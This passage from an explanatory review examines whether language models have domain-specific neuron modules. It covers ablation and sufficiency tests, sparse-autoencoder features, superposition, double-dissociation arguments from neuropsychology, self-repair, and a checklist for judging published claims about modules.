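If reuse is 100%, the model relies on the same units for every example. A second measure, the specificity gap, is the extra loss from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

| Units | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 |

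When the units are large, the model appears to use the same ones for every example of a task, but it also appears to use them for every other task. The neurons it uses look specific to a task, but most of them differ from one example to the next.

Large units show high reuse partly because there are so few of them. Gemma-2-2B has 26 feed-forward blocks, and an example circuit holds up to 24 units, nearly all of which were feed-forward blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so high reuse and low specificity are almost unavoidable in this model, whatever its neurons do. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so separate neurons for addition and for colours could easily be in the same block, and removing the block would remove both.

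Llama-3.2-3B has much more room for different circuits, but 17 units still appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were feed-forward blocks. One of the three attention heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such shared parts perform general functions that every task requires, and that reusing them may help a model handle new tasks.

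For most tasks, ablating only the units that were in the task's circuit but not in another's harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25% on average. Some tasks can therefore have fairly specific parts even at this coarse level.

Few neurons recur across example circuits, but those that do can matter a great deal. In Gemma-2-2B, only about 170 of 239,616 neurons appeared in at least half of the example circuits for hard science questions, yet ablating them cut the model's accuracy on those questions by more than half.

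Li and Subramani's method mainly finds neurons that help select the right answer letter, so the neurons it found are probably not science neurons. They scored each unit by comparing each science question with a version that listed the same options in a different order. Both versions have the same scientific content, so a neuron that responds steadily to that content would score near zero. The circuits for easy and hard science questions overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, far more than those of other tasks, but this may reflect the questions' shared format as much as their subject.

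Comparing larger neuron sets reduces specificity here, as it does for Han and colleagues. Increasing each example circuit from 10% to 30% of the neurons reduced the specificity gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points. The neuron circuits for whole tasks are also a much smaller fraction of the model than the circuits of blocks and heads, which probably contributes to the difference between the table's two rows.

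Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with a different way of scoring units and found a different circuit. Their main method is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over several points between the altered and the original input, so the estimate depends less on the gradient at any single point. The alternative replaces the gradient with a signal from relevance propagation, the technique Le and Li used.

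For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for large units and 0.16 for neurons. For large units, the main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered those circuits more than changing the task did. An overlap of 0.16 between small sets of neurons is well above chance, but most of the selected neurons still differ.

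Both neuron circuits were nonetheless specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Each method may find part of a larger set, or a task may depend on several groups of neurons, and removing any one group can disrupt it. In either case, it would be misleading to call the set found by one method *the* addition module.

**Learned features.** Neurons may be the wrong units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each has a single meaning. Li and Subramani used published autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features per layer.

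Features gave much the same results as neurons. Ablating a task's own features lowered its accuracy more than ablating other tasks' features did, by 28.3% of the original accuracy. This difference was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for large units. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that gap came from addition. The main advantage of features was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features per task, compared with 2,242 neurons. A dictionary four times as large didn't increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

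The task about named people shows why reuse can be low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while those that identify the right person vary by example. Keeping only the units that recur would therefore miss the ones that identify the person.

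Features could be better units than these results suggest. The autoencoders failed to capture between 6% and 53% of the variation in the model's activations, depending on the layer. Ablating features left this remainder in place, so any task information in it survived.

### Modules that no single neuron follows

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes one explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping patterns of activity across many neurons.

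A module can be invisible to neuron ablation even without this shortage. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 1 on biology text, and 1 and −1 on history text. Later layers detect biology from the average of the two activations and history from half their difference:

biology signal = (a₁ + a₂) / 2, history signal = (a₁ − a₂) / 2.

Both neurons have an absolute activation of 1 on both subjects, so each has a domain share of 0.50 and neither looks selective. Setting the first neuron to zero halves the biology signal on biology text and the history signal on history text. A damage matrix for these neurons would be flat.

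The researcher could instead subtract the biology signal from both activations. Biology text would then give 0 and 0, while history text would still give 1 and −1, so this removes biology completely and leaves history untouched. The biology module lies along a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons, that doesn't line up with either neuron alone. A linear probe would find it easily, which could explain why Armstrong and colleagues could decode academic subjects without finding any subject neurons.

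Superposition makes even directions harder to separate. If three features share two neurons, their directions can be spaced at most 120 degrees apart. At that spacing, removing one direction weakens each of the other two features by 25%, the square of the cosine of the angle between them. With thousands of neurons, many directions can be nearly at right angles, and the loss would be only 1% at a cosine of 0.1.

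This may explain the weak results on academic subjects, but nobody has shown that it does. Li and Subramani found that learned features were no more specific than neurons, which counts against the idea that better directions would reveal cleaner modules. However, they tested only one model and didn't compare academic subjects.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills were spread over neurons in toy networks trained on a task whose correct division into skills was known in advance. Each input had 18 random bits and six switches, each assigned three of the bits. If one switch was on, a network had to determine whether its three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. If three switches were on, it had to do the same for all nine of their bits. The networks learned two families of problems, one with switches 0 to 2 and the other with switches 3 to 5.

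The two families of problems depended on separate bits, but the networks often used the same neurons for both. The researchers removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover one family's nine-bit problem with a little retraining. They could often partly recover the other family's problem too. How much the two families shared neurons depended heavily on the random seed used in training.

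This gives reason to doubt the token hypothesis, because relying on separate inputs wasn't enough to produce separate neurons. The parallel is imperfect because every example included random values for all 18 bits, whereas a Chinese text contains few English tokens. The effect of the seed also complicates comparisons between published language models, since each normally comes from a single full training run.

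Training can also reduce the mixing. Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on one family's nine-bit problem, with a penalty on the total size of each neuron's weights:

R = sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights).

The penalty encourages the network to do without whole neurons. Afterwards, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing that problem, and they could no longer recover the other family's problem. So even if a model has no detachable module for a subject, further training might create one.

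### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of the token hypothesis would be to train small models on two copies of English, varying how many tokens the copies share, as *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* did, and then look for neurons specific to each copy. If the hypothesis is right, there should be many such neurons when the copies share no tokens, and fewer as shared tokens cover more of the text. Each condition would need several random seeds.

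With two real languages, the researchers would also have to choose which tokens to share. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) trained bilingual models that shared either tokens with similar meanings or tokens with different meanings. In distant pairs such as English and Chinese, tokens with different meanings ended up with similar input vectors just because the languages shared them. Researchers who ignored meaning could mistake this confusion for an effect of the amount of overlap.

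Testing whether dedicated neurons form only where domains have separate tokens requires two domains with the same tokens. Half of the training text could be ordinary English, and the other half English with the words of each sentence in reverse order. Each word would be equally common in both halves, but the correct next word would usually differ. If the model developed neurons that it needed only for reversed text, separate tokens would not be necessary for dedicated neurons to form. That result would instead support the idea that they form when a domain changes the prediction at nearly every token.

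**Nested domains.** Researchers could score the same neurons for science, for biology and for genetics, comparing each domain with others at the same level. This matters because a broad category can hide a very selective neuron. Suppose a category contains nine equally common topics, and a neuron has an activation of 9 on genetics and 1 on everything else. Its average for the category is (9 + 8 × 1) / 9, or 1.89. If there are three other categories, its share for this one is

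1.89 / (1.89 + 3) = 0.39.

That is about equal to the 99th percentile of the subject shares Armstrong and colleagues found, and far below their threshold of 0.60. A neuron nine times as active on genetics as on anything else would therefore have failed their test. They acknowledge that finer categories might reveal more structure.

A damage matrix for nested domains should not be symmetric. Removing genetics neurons should harm genetics most and biology a little, in proportion to how much of the biology test is about genetics. Removing neurons that the model needs for all of biology should harm genetics as much as the rest of biology. In another experiment by Michaud and colleagues, 27 of 40 networks learned a combined problem when they were also trained on its simpler parts, but none of 40 learned it when trained on the combined problem alone. If an advanced subject builds on simpler skills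 in the same way, ablating the neurons for those skills should damage it too, which shouldn't count as a failure of specificity.

A single experiment could test for neurons specific to languages, subjects, narrow topics and kinds of reasoning, using the same models, replacement values and set sizes throughout. It would measure how much ablation raises NLL on new texts and subtract the increase caused by ablating several matched random sets. Ablating blocks, neurons and learned directions on the same texts would show how much the results depend on the type of unit ablated.

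An easier first step would be to apply each August 2026 study's scoring method to the other study's tasks. If domain share finds nothing specific in the reasoning tasks of Han and colleagues, or a gradient-based score finds specific neurons for academic subjects, the scoring method explains much of the disagreement. Attribution patching needs pairs of questions with different answers, and creating them by reordering the options would select neurons for answer letters. It would be better to change a fact in the question so that a different answer becomes correct, or to multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient, which doesn't require a second version of the question.

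## What an ablation result can show about modules

A diagonal damage matrix is evidence that a model has modules, but systems without modules can produce one too. Inferring modules from the matrix means assuming that the model normally uses the ablated neurons for the domain where ablation lowers performance, that other domains don't depend on them, and that the name of the domain describes what the neurons do. Neuropsychologists have argued about similar assumptions since the 1950s, and most of their arguments also apply to language models.

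### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, ablating neuron set A harms only task 1 and ablating neuron set B harms only task 2. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the term to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked in 1955 whether damage to the temporal lobes affects vision specifically. Teuber pointed out that an intact sense of touch would not establish this, because vision might just be more easily damaged.

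A lesion can impair one task and spare another even when no part of the brain serves only the impaired task. Karl Lashley found that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, whichever part it was, but managed a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one because the complex maze is more sensitive to damage. A second lesion that impaired the simpler maze but spared the complex one would rule out this explanation, because damage that impairs the less sensitive task would also impair the more sensitive one.

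Teuber thought a double dissociation gave conclusive proof of separate functions. Davies argues that it supports an inference to the best explanation, which means that researchers should accept separate modules if such modules explain the pattern better than the alternatives.

Neuropsychologists must also assume that a damaged brain hasn't reorganised and that both patients' brains had the same structure before the injury. Ablation in a language model requires neither assumption, since the weights stay fixed and the researcher makes both lesions in the same model. A researcher who generalises to other models needs the second assumption again. In the toy networks of Michaud and colleagues, the random seed alone strongly affected how much two skills shared neurons.

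Two opposite losses can still come from a single shared resource, as Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains. Suppose two tasks use the same pool of neurons. Task 1 suffers as soon as the pool shrinks but then levels off, while task 2 holds up until most of the pool has gone. The losses might look like this, in percentage points:

| Ablated set | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
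|---|---|---|
| A, which removes 20% of the pool | 30 | 10 |
| B, which removes 60% of the pool | 40 | 70 |

Ablating set A mainly harms task 1 and ablating set B mainly harms task 2, so both sets look specific, but B does more harm than A on both tasks. If both tasks rely on a single pool of neurons, and losing more of it never helps, then one set must do more harm on both tasks. A result in which A does more harm on task 1 and B does more harm on task 2 therefore rules out a single pool. Making the two sets the same size doesn't rule it out, because one set may contain more of the neurons that both tasks need.

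### Double dissociation without modules

In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice (1991) defended using dissociations but accepted that differences in resources could make them misleading. He recommended relying on "strong" dissociations, where a patient does far better on one task than on the other, and "classical" ones, where performance on the better task is normal. He also argued that theories based on patients agreed with theories based on healthy people, which would be surprising if the dissociations were mostly artefacts.

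Shallice listed systems that can produce double dissociations without having modules. One is a topographic map, a sheet of neurons in which neighbouring neurons represent similar values. If the sheet represents positions from left to right, damage at one end impairs perception only of objects on the left, and damage at the other end impairs perception only of objects on the right, even though no boundary divides the sheet into a left module and a right module. Similarly, if the neurons in a language model varied gradually from those used for informal writing to those used for formal writing, a researcher who compared only chat messages with legal contracts could find two apparently separate sets of neurons.

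The best-known counterexample is a small neural network that reads words. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged it in different places and found a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth". McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that one group of connections carried information forward from a word's spelling to its meaning, and another ran in loops that helped the network settle on a meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the loops and depended less on the forward connections. Damaging the loops therefore impaired the reading of concrete words more, while damaging the forward connections impaired the reading of abstract words more.

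The network did have two parts with different jobs, but neither job was processing concrete words or processing abstract words. For this reason, Bullinaria thinks Plaut's disagreement with defenders of the method is mostly about terminology. The example is still a serious warning for research on domain neurons. Suppose a language model has some neurons for arithmetic and others for recalling facts. If physics questions need more arithmetic and history questions need more recall, ablating each set separately would produce a double dissociation between physics and history. A researcher might then report a physics module, a mistake that testing the model on plain arithmetic would reveal.

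Bullinaria's own conclusion is more favourable to the method. He argues that in networks with no separate parts, damage normally produces losses in one direction only, because items that follow a regular pattern survive better than exceptions. Earlier simulations that seemed to show otherwise were mostly so small that single neurons acted as modules. But he describes an exception in which general damage produces a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency protects the irregular items and regularity protects the rare ones. Domains in a language model also differ in how common and how predictable they are, so these differences could affect a damage matrix.

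In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) also found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to chance. If random lesions vary in which task they harm more, a few will be extreme in each direction. For example, if the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 5 points, the most extreme of 1,000 random lesions will harm one task about 16 points more than the other. Chance matters less for domain neurons, because researchers normally choose each set of neurons by its score before they measure any damage. It becomes a problem if they try many sets and report the best pair.

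Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001) object in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* that the search for dissociations already assumes modules. Researchers have no fixed criteria for a pure case, so when a patient has additional problems, they can always look for a purer one. Similarly, someone who ablates neurons in a language model and finds damage in other domains could narrow the domain or raise the threshold until the damage disappears, so that no result would count against modules. Choosing the domains, the threshold and the acceptable damage in advance would answer this objection.

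A system can also have modules that double dissociations don't reveal. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, lesioned the parts of a simple electrical system one by one and concluded that the dissociations typically won't match the system's actual modules.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the same thing on a much larger system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early games console, removed the transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start.

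Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and in some cases only Donkey Kong or only Space Invaders. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs make a perfect double dissociation, yet the chip has no part dedicated to either game. Jonas and Kording point out that transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two digits. Removing a transistor may stop only Donkey Kong because the other two games don't use a particular operation when they start. Its removal would probably also stop other games that use that operation.

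The chip does have modules, including registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit. They don't show up separately in this experiment because its tasks are games, and every game uses most of the modules. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. For a language model, this is a reason to prefer simple tasks to exam questions, and to test a set of neurons on new tasks from its domain, as Han and colleagues did. If the set mattered only because of a quirk in one task, ablating it would do little damage to performance on the others.

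### Keeping a set and removing the rest

A researcher can look for groups of neurons that a model often uses together and then find out what they do, instead of starting with domains. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B with ten million text prompts in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction, and selected the five neurons with the largest values in each layer. They linked neurons that were selected together much more often than expected by chance. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

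They tested the groups on another ten million prompts. Besides ablating each group, they ran a *sufficiency test*, which keeps the group and removes the other neurons around it. They measured how much the predictions changed with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p × log(p/q),

where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the damaged model's. It is zero if the predictions are identical. A group passes on a given prompt if, for some selection of the layers it occupies,

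- zeroing the group in those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7
- zeroing *all* feed-forward neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7
- zeroing all of them except the group changes it by at most 0.2

Zeroing everything in those layers is a necessary comparison because if the model doesn't need them for the prompt, keeping any group of neurons would seem sufficient. In both tests that remove the rest of a layer, the researchers keep a few neurons that matter for over 20% of prompts.

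One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On random prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six and the few always-important neurons, while zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. Zeroing all but the always-important neurons gave 3.15, less than zeroing the six alone. The other neurons in those layers therefore seem to make the prediction worse when the six aren't active to counteract them.

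The same six neurons preserve the prediction when almost everything else in their layers is removed, which is stronger evidence than ablation alone. If zeroing them had merely put the model into an abnormal state, there would be no reason to expect this. The result is still limited to those layers. The other 26 layers and all the attention blocks worked normally, and the researchers intervened only at the last token, so the six neurons can't produce the prediction alone.

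On 10.3% of prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that passed all the tests. Because they tried many groups and many selections of layers, some would pass by chance. To estimate how often, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, and the shuffled groups passed on about 3% of prompts. A real group explained the contribution of at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

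Most of these groups do something much narrower than handle a subject or a language. A language model sorted the groups by function, somewhat unreliably, and put 42.3% under common phrases such as "each other". Topics such as football or abstract algebra accounted for 9.0% of groups and only 3.0% of the prompts explained. One group performs multiplication, and the model it belongs to uses it for simple arithmetic, finding prime factors and converting kilometres to miles. This group is more like the processor's arithmetic unit than a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. A researcher who ablated it and tested the model only on physics and history might well mistake it for a physics module.

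The tests don't fully show that a group is specific, because the researchers tested each group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons was among the highest-scoring. The "an" group does look specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed end in the article "an".

Michaud and colleagues tested sufficiency on a much broader domain by trying to cut Llama-3.2-1B down to a model for Python code. They removed the neurons that scored lowest for importance to Python, then trained the model a little more on Python. It did no better than a model from which they had removed random neurons. They take this as a sign that the model has no clear division into Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none that their score can detect. But the extra training may have rebuilt whatever the random removal destroyed, so the result is better evidence of how easily the model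 relearns Python than of where it kept Python before.

### Selectivity and importance

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance in image classifiers. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos then changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the objective that rewarded or penalised units for responding to a single class. One network kept its accuracy with less than half its usual selectivity, and rewarding selectivity made networks less accurate. These networks evidently didn't need highly selective units to tell the classes apart.

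Shilov and colleagues found similar evidence in a language model. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, they formed groups from neurons chosen by different scores and compared how many new prompts the groups explained.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Size of the activation | 2.7% |
| Activation relative to the neuron's own average and spread | 2.5% |
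| None (shuffled groups) | 2.9% |

Scores based only on activity did no better than shuffling. This includes the score that picks each neuron that is more active than usual for that neuron, which is the closest of these scores to a measure of selectivity.

These tests concern single predictions, where the important neurons change from one token to the next. Activity can be a much better guide to which neurons matter when a domain affects nearly every token, as the damage from ablating Armstrong and colleagues' Chinese neurons shows. But LAPE's Vietnamese neurons were also selective, and Llama 2 could answer reading questions without them. Selectivity is a reasonable way to find neurons to test, but only an intervention can show whether the model needs them.

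### Neurons that the model uses but can do without

Ablation can also miss neurons that contribute to the model's output. The six neurons in the "an" group can largely replace one another. Shilov and colleagues removed every combination of the six while keeping all other neurons in their layers switched off, except the always-important ones.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
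| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Someone who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though the one in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when the others are ablated. Ablating several neurons together can lead to the same mistake. Selecting neurons by a score could identify most of the group but miss the two in layers 5 and 12. Ablating the other four would then do little harm, because those two are enough to bring the divergence down to about 0.2.

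Other groups are much less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Li and Subramani selected neurons for working out which of two people receives an object, but ablating them did not change accuracy on that task. Redundancy may also explain this result. The selected set may also have left out the neurons that matter, if those neurons vary between examples as the features for this task did.

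Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call *self-repair*. Part of this effect is a by-product of normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before turning it into a prediction, so removing one contribution makes the others larger after rescaling. Suppose a neuron contributes 3 towards the correct token, other neurons contribute 4, and everything unrelated to that token has a size of 10 in a perpendicular direction. The stream's size is then √(7² + 10²), or 12.2, and the rescaled signal for the correct token is 7/12.2 = 0.57. Without the neuron, the size falls to √(4² + 10²), or 10.8, and the signal is 4/10.8 = 0.37. If the scale had stayed at 12.2, the signal would have been 0.33. Rescaling therefore offsets about 18% of the drop.

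Later neurons can also respond to the ablation. If some of them normally suppress strong predictions, they will suppress a prediction less when the ablation weakens it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after removing single attention heads. They found it across several model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Rescaling alone could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. These results are for single attention heads, so they may not hold for large sets of neurons.

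A researcher can check for self-repair by ablating the neurons twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later layers fixed at their usual values. If the second ablation does more harm, the later layers were compensating in the first. In that case, the model does use the neurons, although it can do without them.

### Damage that has another cause

A large loss on the diagonal doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability, because a model that no longer favours Chinese tokens may still understand Chinese.

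A model may also do badly on a domain because the ablation has broken the whole model. When Cui and colleagues zeroed the weights that mattered most across languages, classifiers trained on the model's output became worse at recovering sentence structure in English, French and Chinese. They conclude that these weights support structure, but the same ablation raised perplexity into the millions, so almost any information might have become harder to recover.

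Selecting and testing neurons on the same texts can produce a loss from noise alone. Suppose no neuron matters more for biology than for anything else, but each neuron's measured effect on a sample of biology questions varies by chance, with a standard deviation of s. The top 2% of neurons will have an average measured effect of about 2.4s on those questions, but an average of zero on new ones. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by selecting units on 1,000 examples per task and measuring accuracy on 200 others.

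### Networks whose modules are known

The best way to learn how often the test gives a wrong answer is to run it on networks where the right answer is known. Jonas and Kording recommend this for methods in neuroscience, and it is much easier with artificial networks.

The networks of Michaud and colleagues often mixed two separate skills in the same neurons. A diagonal damage matrix would have been wrong for such a network. The researcher therefore has to control where the network stores each skill as well as which skills it learns.

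Recovering neurons that another method has found is a weaker check. Shilov and colleagues compared their score with 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that earlier research had linked to addition. Their 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28, while 40 random neurons would on average include fewer than one. This shows that the two methods agree, but both could miss the same neurons.

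The DEMix models described earlier have modules by design, since each domain has its own block of feed-forward weights. A researcher could hide the labels, score all the neurons and see whether the selected sets match the blocks. This would be an easy test, because a block can be inactive outside its domain. Gradient routing, a method Michaud and colleagues mention, could provide a harder test. It trains a network so that what it learns from chosen data ends up in chosen components. A researcher could use it to put biology into 500 chosen neurons, train a second network without routing, and run the same ablation test on both.

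Repeating this many times would give a detection rate, the share of real modules that the test finds, and a false-alarm rate, the share of networks without modules in which it seems to find one. These rates determine how much a result should change anyone's mind:

odds of a module after a positive result = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

odds of a module after a null result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

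If an ablation test detects 90% of modules and has a 10% false alarm rate when there is no module, a null result divides the odds that a module exists by nine. If it detects only 30%, with the same false alarm rate, a null result barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.78, but a positive result still triples them. A test that often misses modules can therefore provide evidence that they exist, even though its null results are almost no evidence against them.

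### How to word a null result

The claim that a model has no biology module is almost always too strong. Shilov and colleagues say that failing to find a group for some behaviour doesn't show that none exists, because there may have been too few relevant prompts, or the score or the clustering may have missed it. A direction across many neurons can also work as a module even when a set of neurons doesn't.

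A report of a null result should name the units, score, threshold, replacement value and test. For the subject experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, one could write: "In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no neuron had more than 60% of its mean absolute activation on one of four broad subjects." This doesn't show whether the model *needs* some neurons mainly for one subject, so the report would need a separate sentence about ablation.

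That second sentence should include the smallest effect the test could have detected. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 5 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of less than 10 points. "Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2 points, and we can't rule out a loss of up to 12" is much more informative than "zeroing these neurons had no effect".

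### A checklist for published claims

Few experiments will pass every check below. Showing that a set of neurons affects one domain more than others requires passing fewer checks than showing that the set is a module.

| Question to ask | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Do the texts for different domains match in format, length and source? | Mistaking neurons for a layout or a style for neurons for a subject |
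| Did the researchers test on texts they hadn't used to select the neurons? | Counting noise or repeated phrases as a domain |
| Did they compare each set with several matched random sets? | Mistaking the harm from losing any neurons for specific harm |
| Does each set harm its own domain most, and does each domain suffer most from its own set? | Mistaking a fragile domain, a destructive set or one shared resource for two modules |
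| Do they report the losses behind each ratio, and did each score have room to fall? | Exaggerated ratios and hidden damage |
| Does the pattern survive another replacement value? | Mistaking the effect of abnormal activations for lost information |
| Does it survive another threshold and another score? | A result that depends on one choice of neurons |
| Does the damage extend to new tasks in the domain and spare simpler skills that other domains share? | A Donkey Kong transistor |
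| Can the model still answer questions about the domain in a neutral format? | Mistaking a loss of output vocabulary for a loss of understanding |
| Does keeping the set preserve performance when the rest of its layers are gone? | Neurons whose removal disrupts a task that they don't perform |
| If ablation did no harm, did the researchers look for redundancy and self-repair? | Dismissing neurons that the model normally uses |
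| Has the method found modules in a network that was built to have them, and none in one that wasn't? | Trusting a test that can't tell the two apart |
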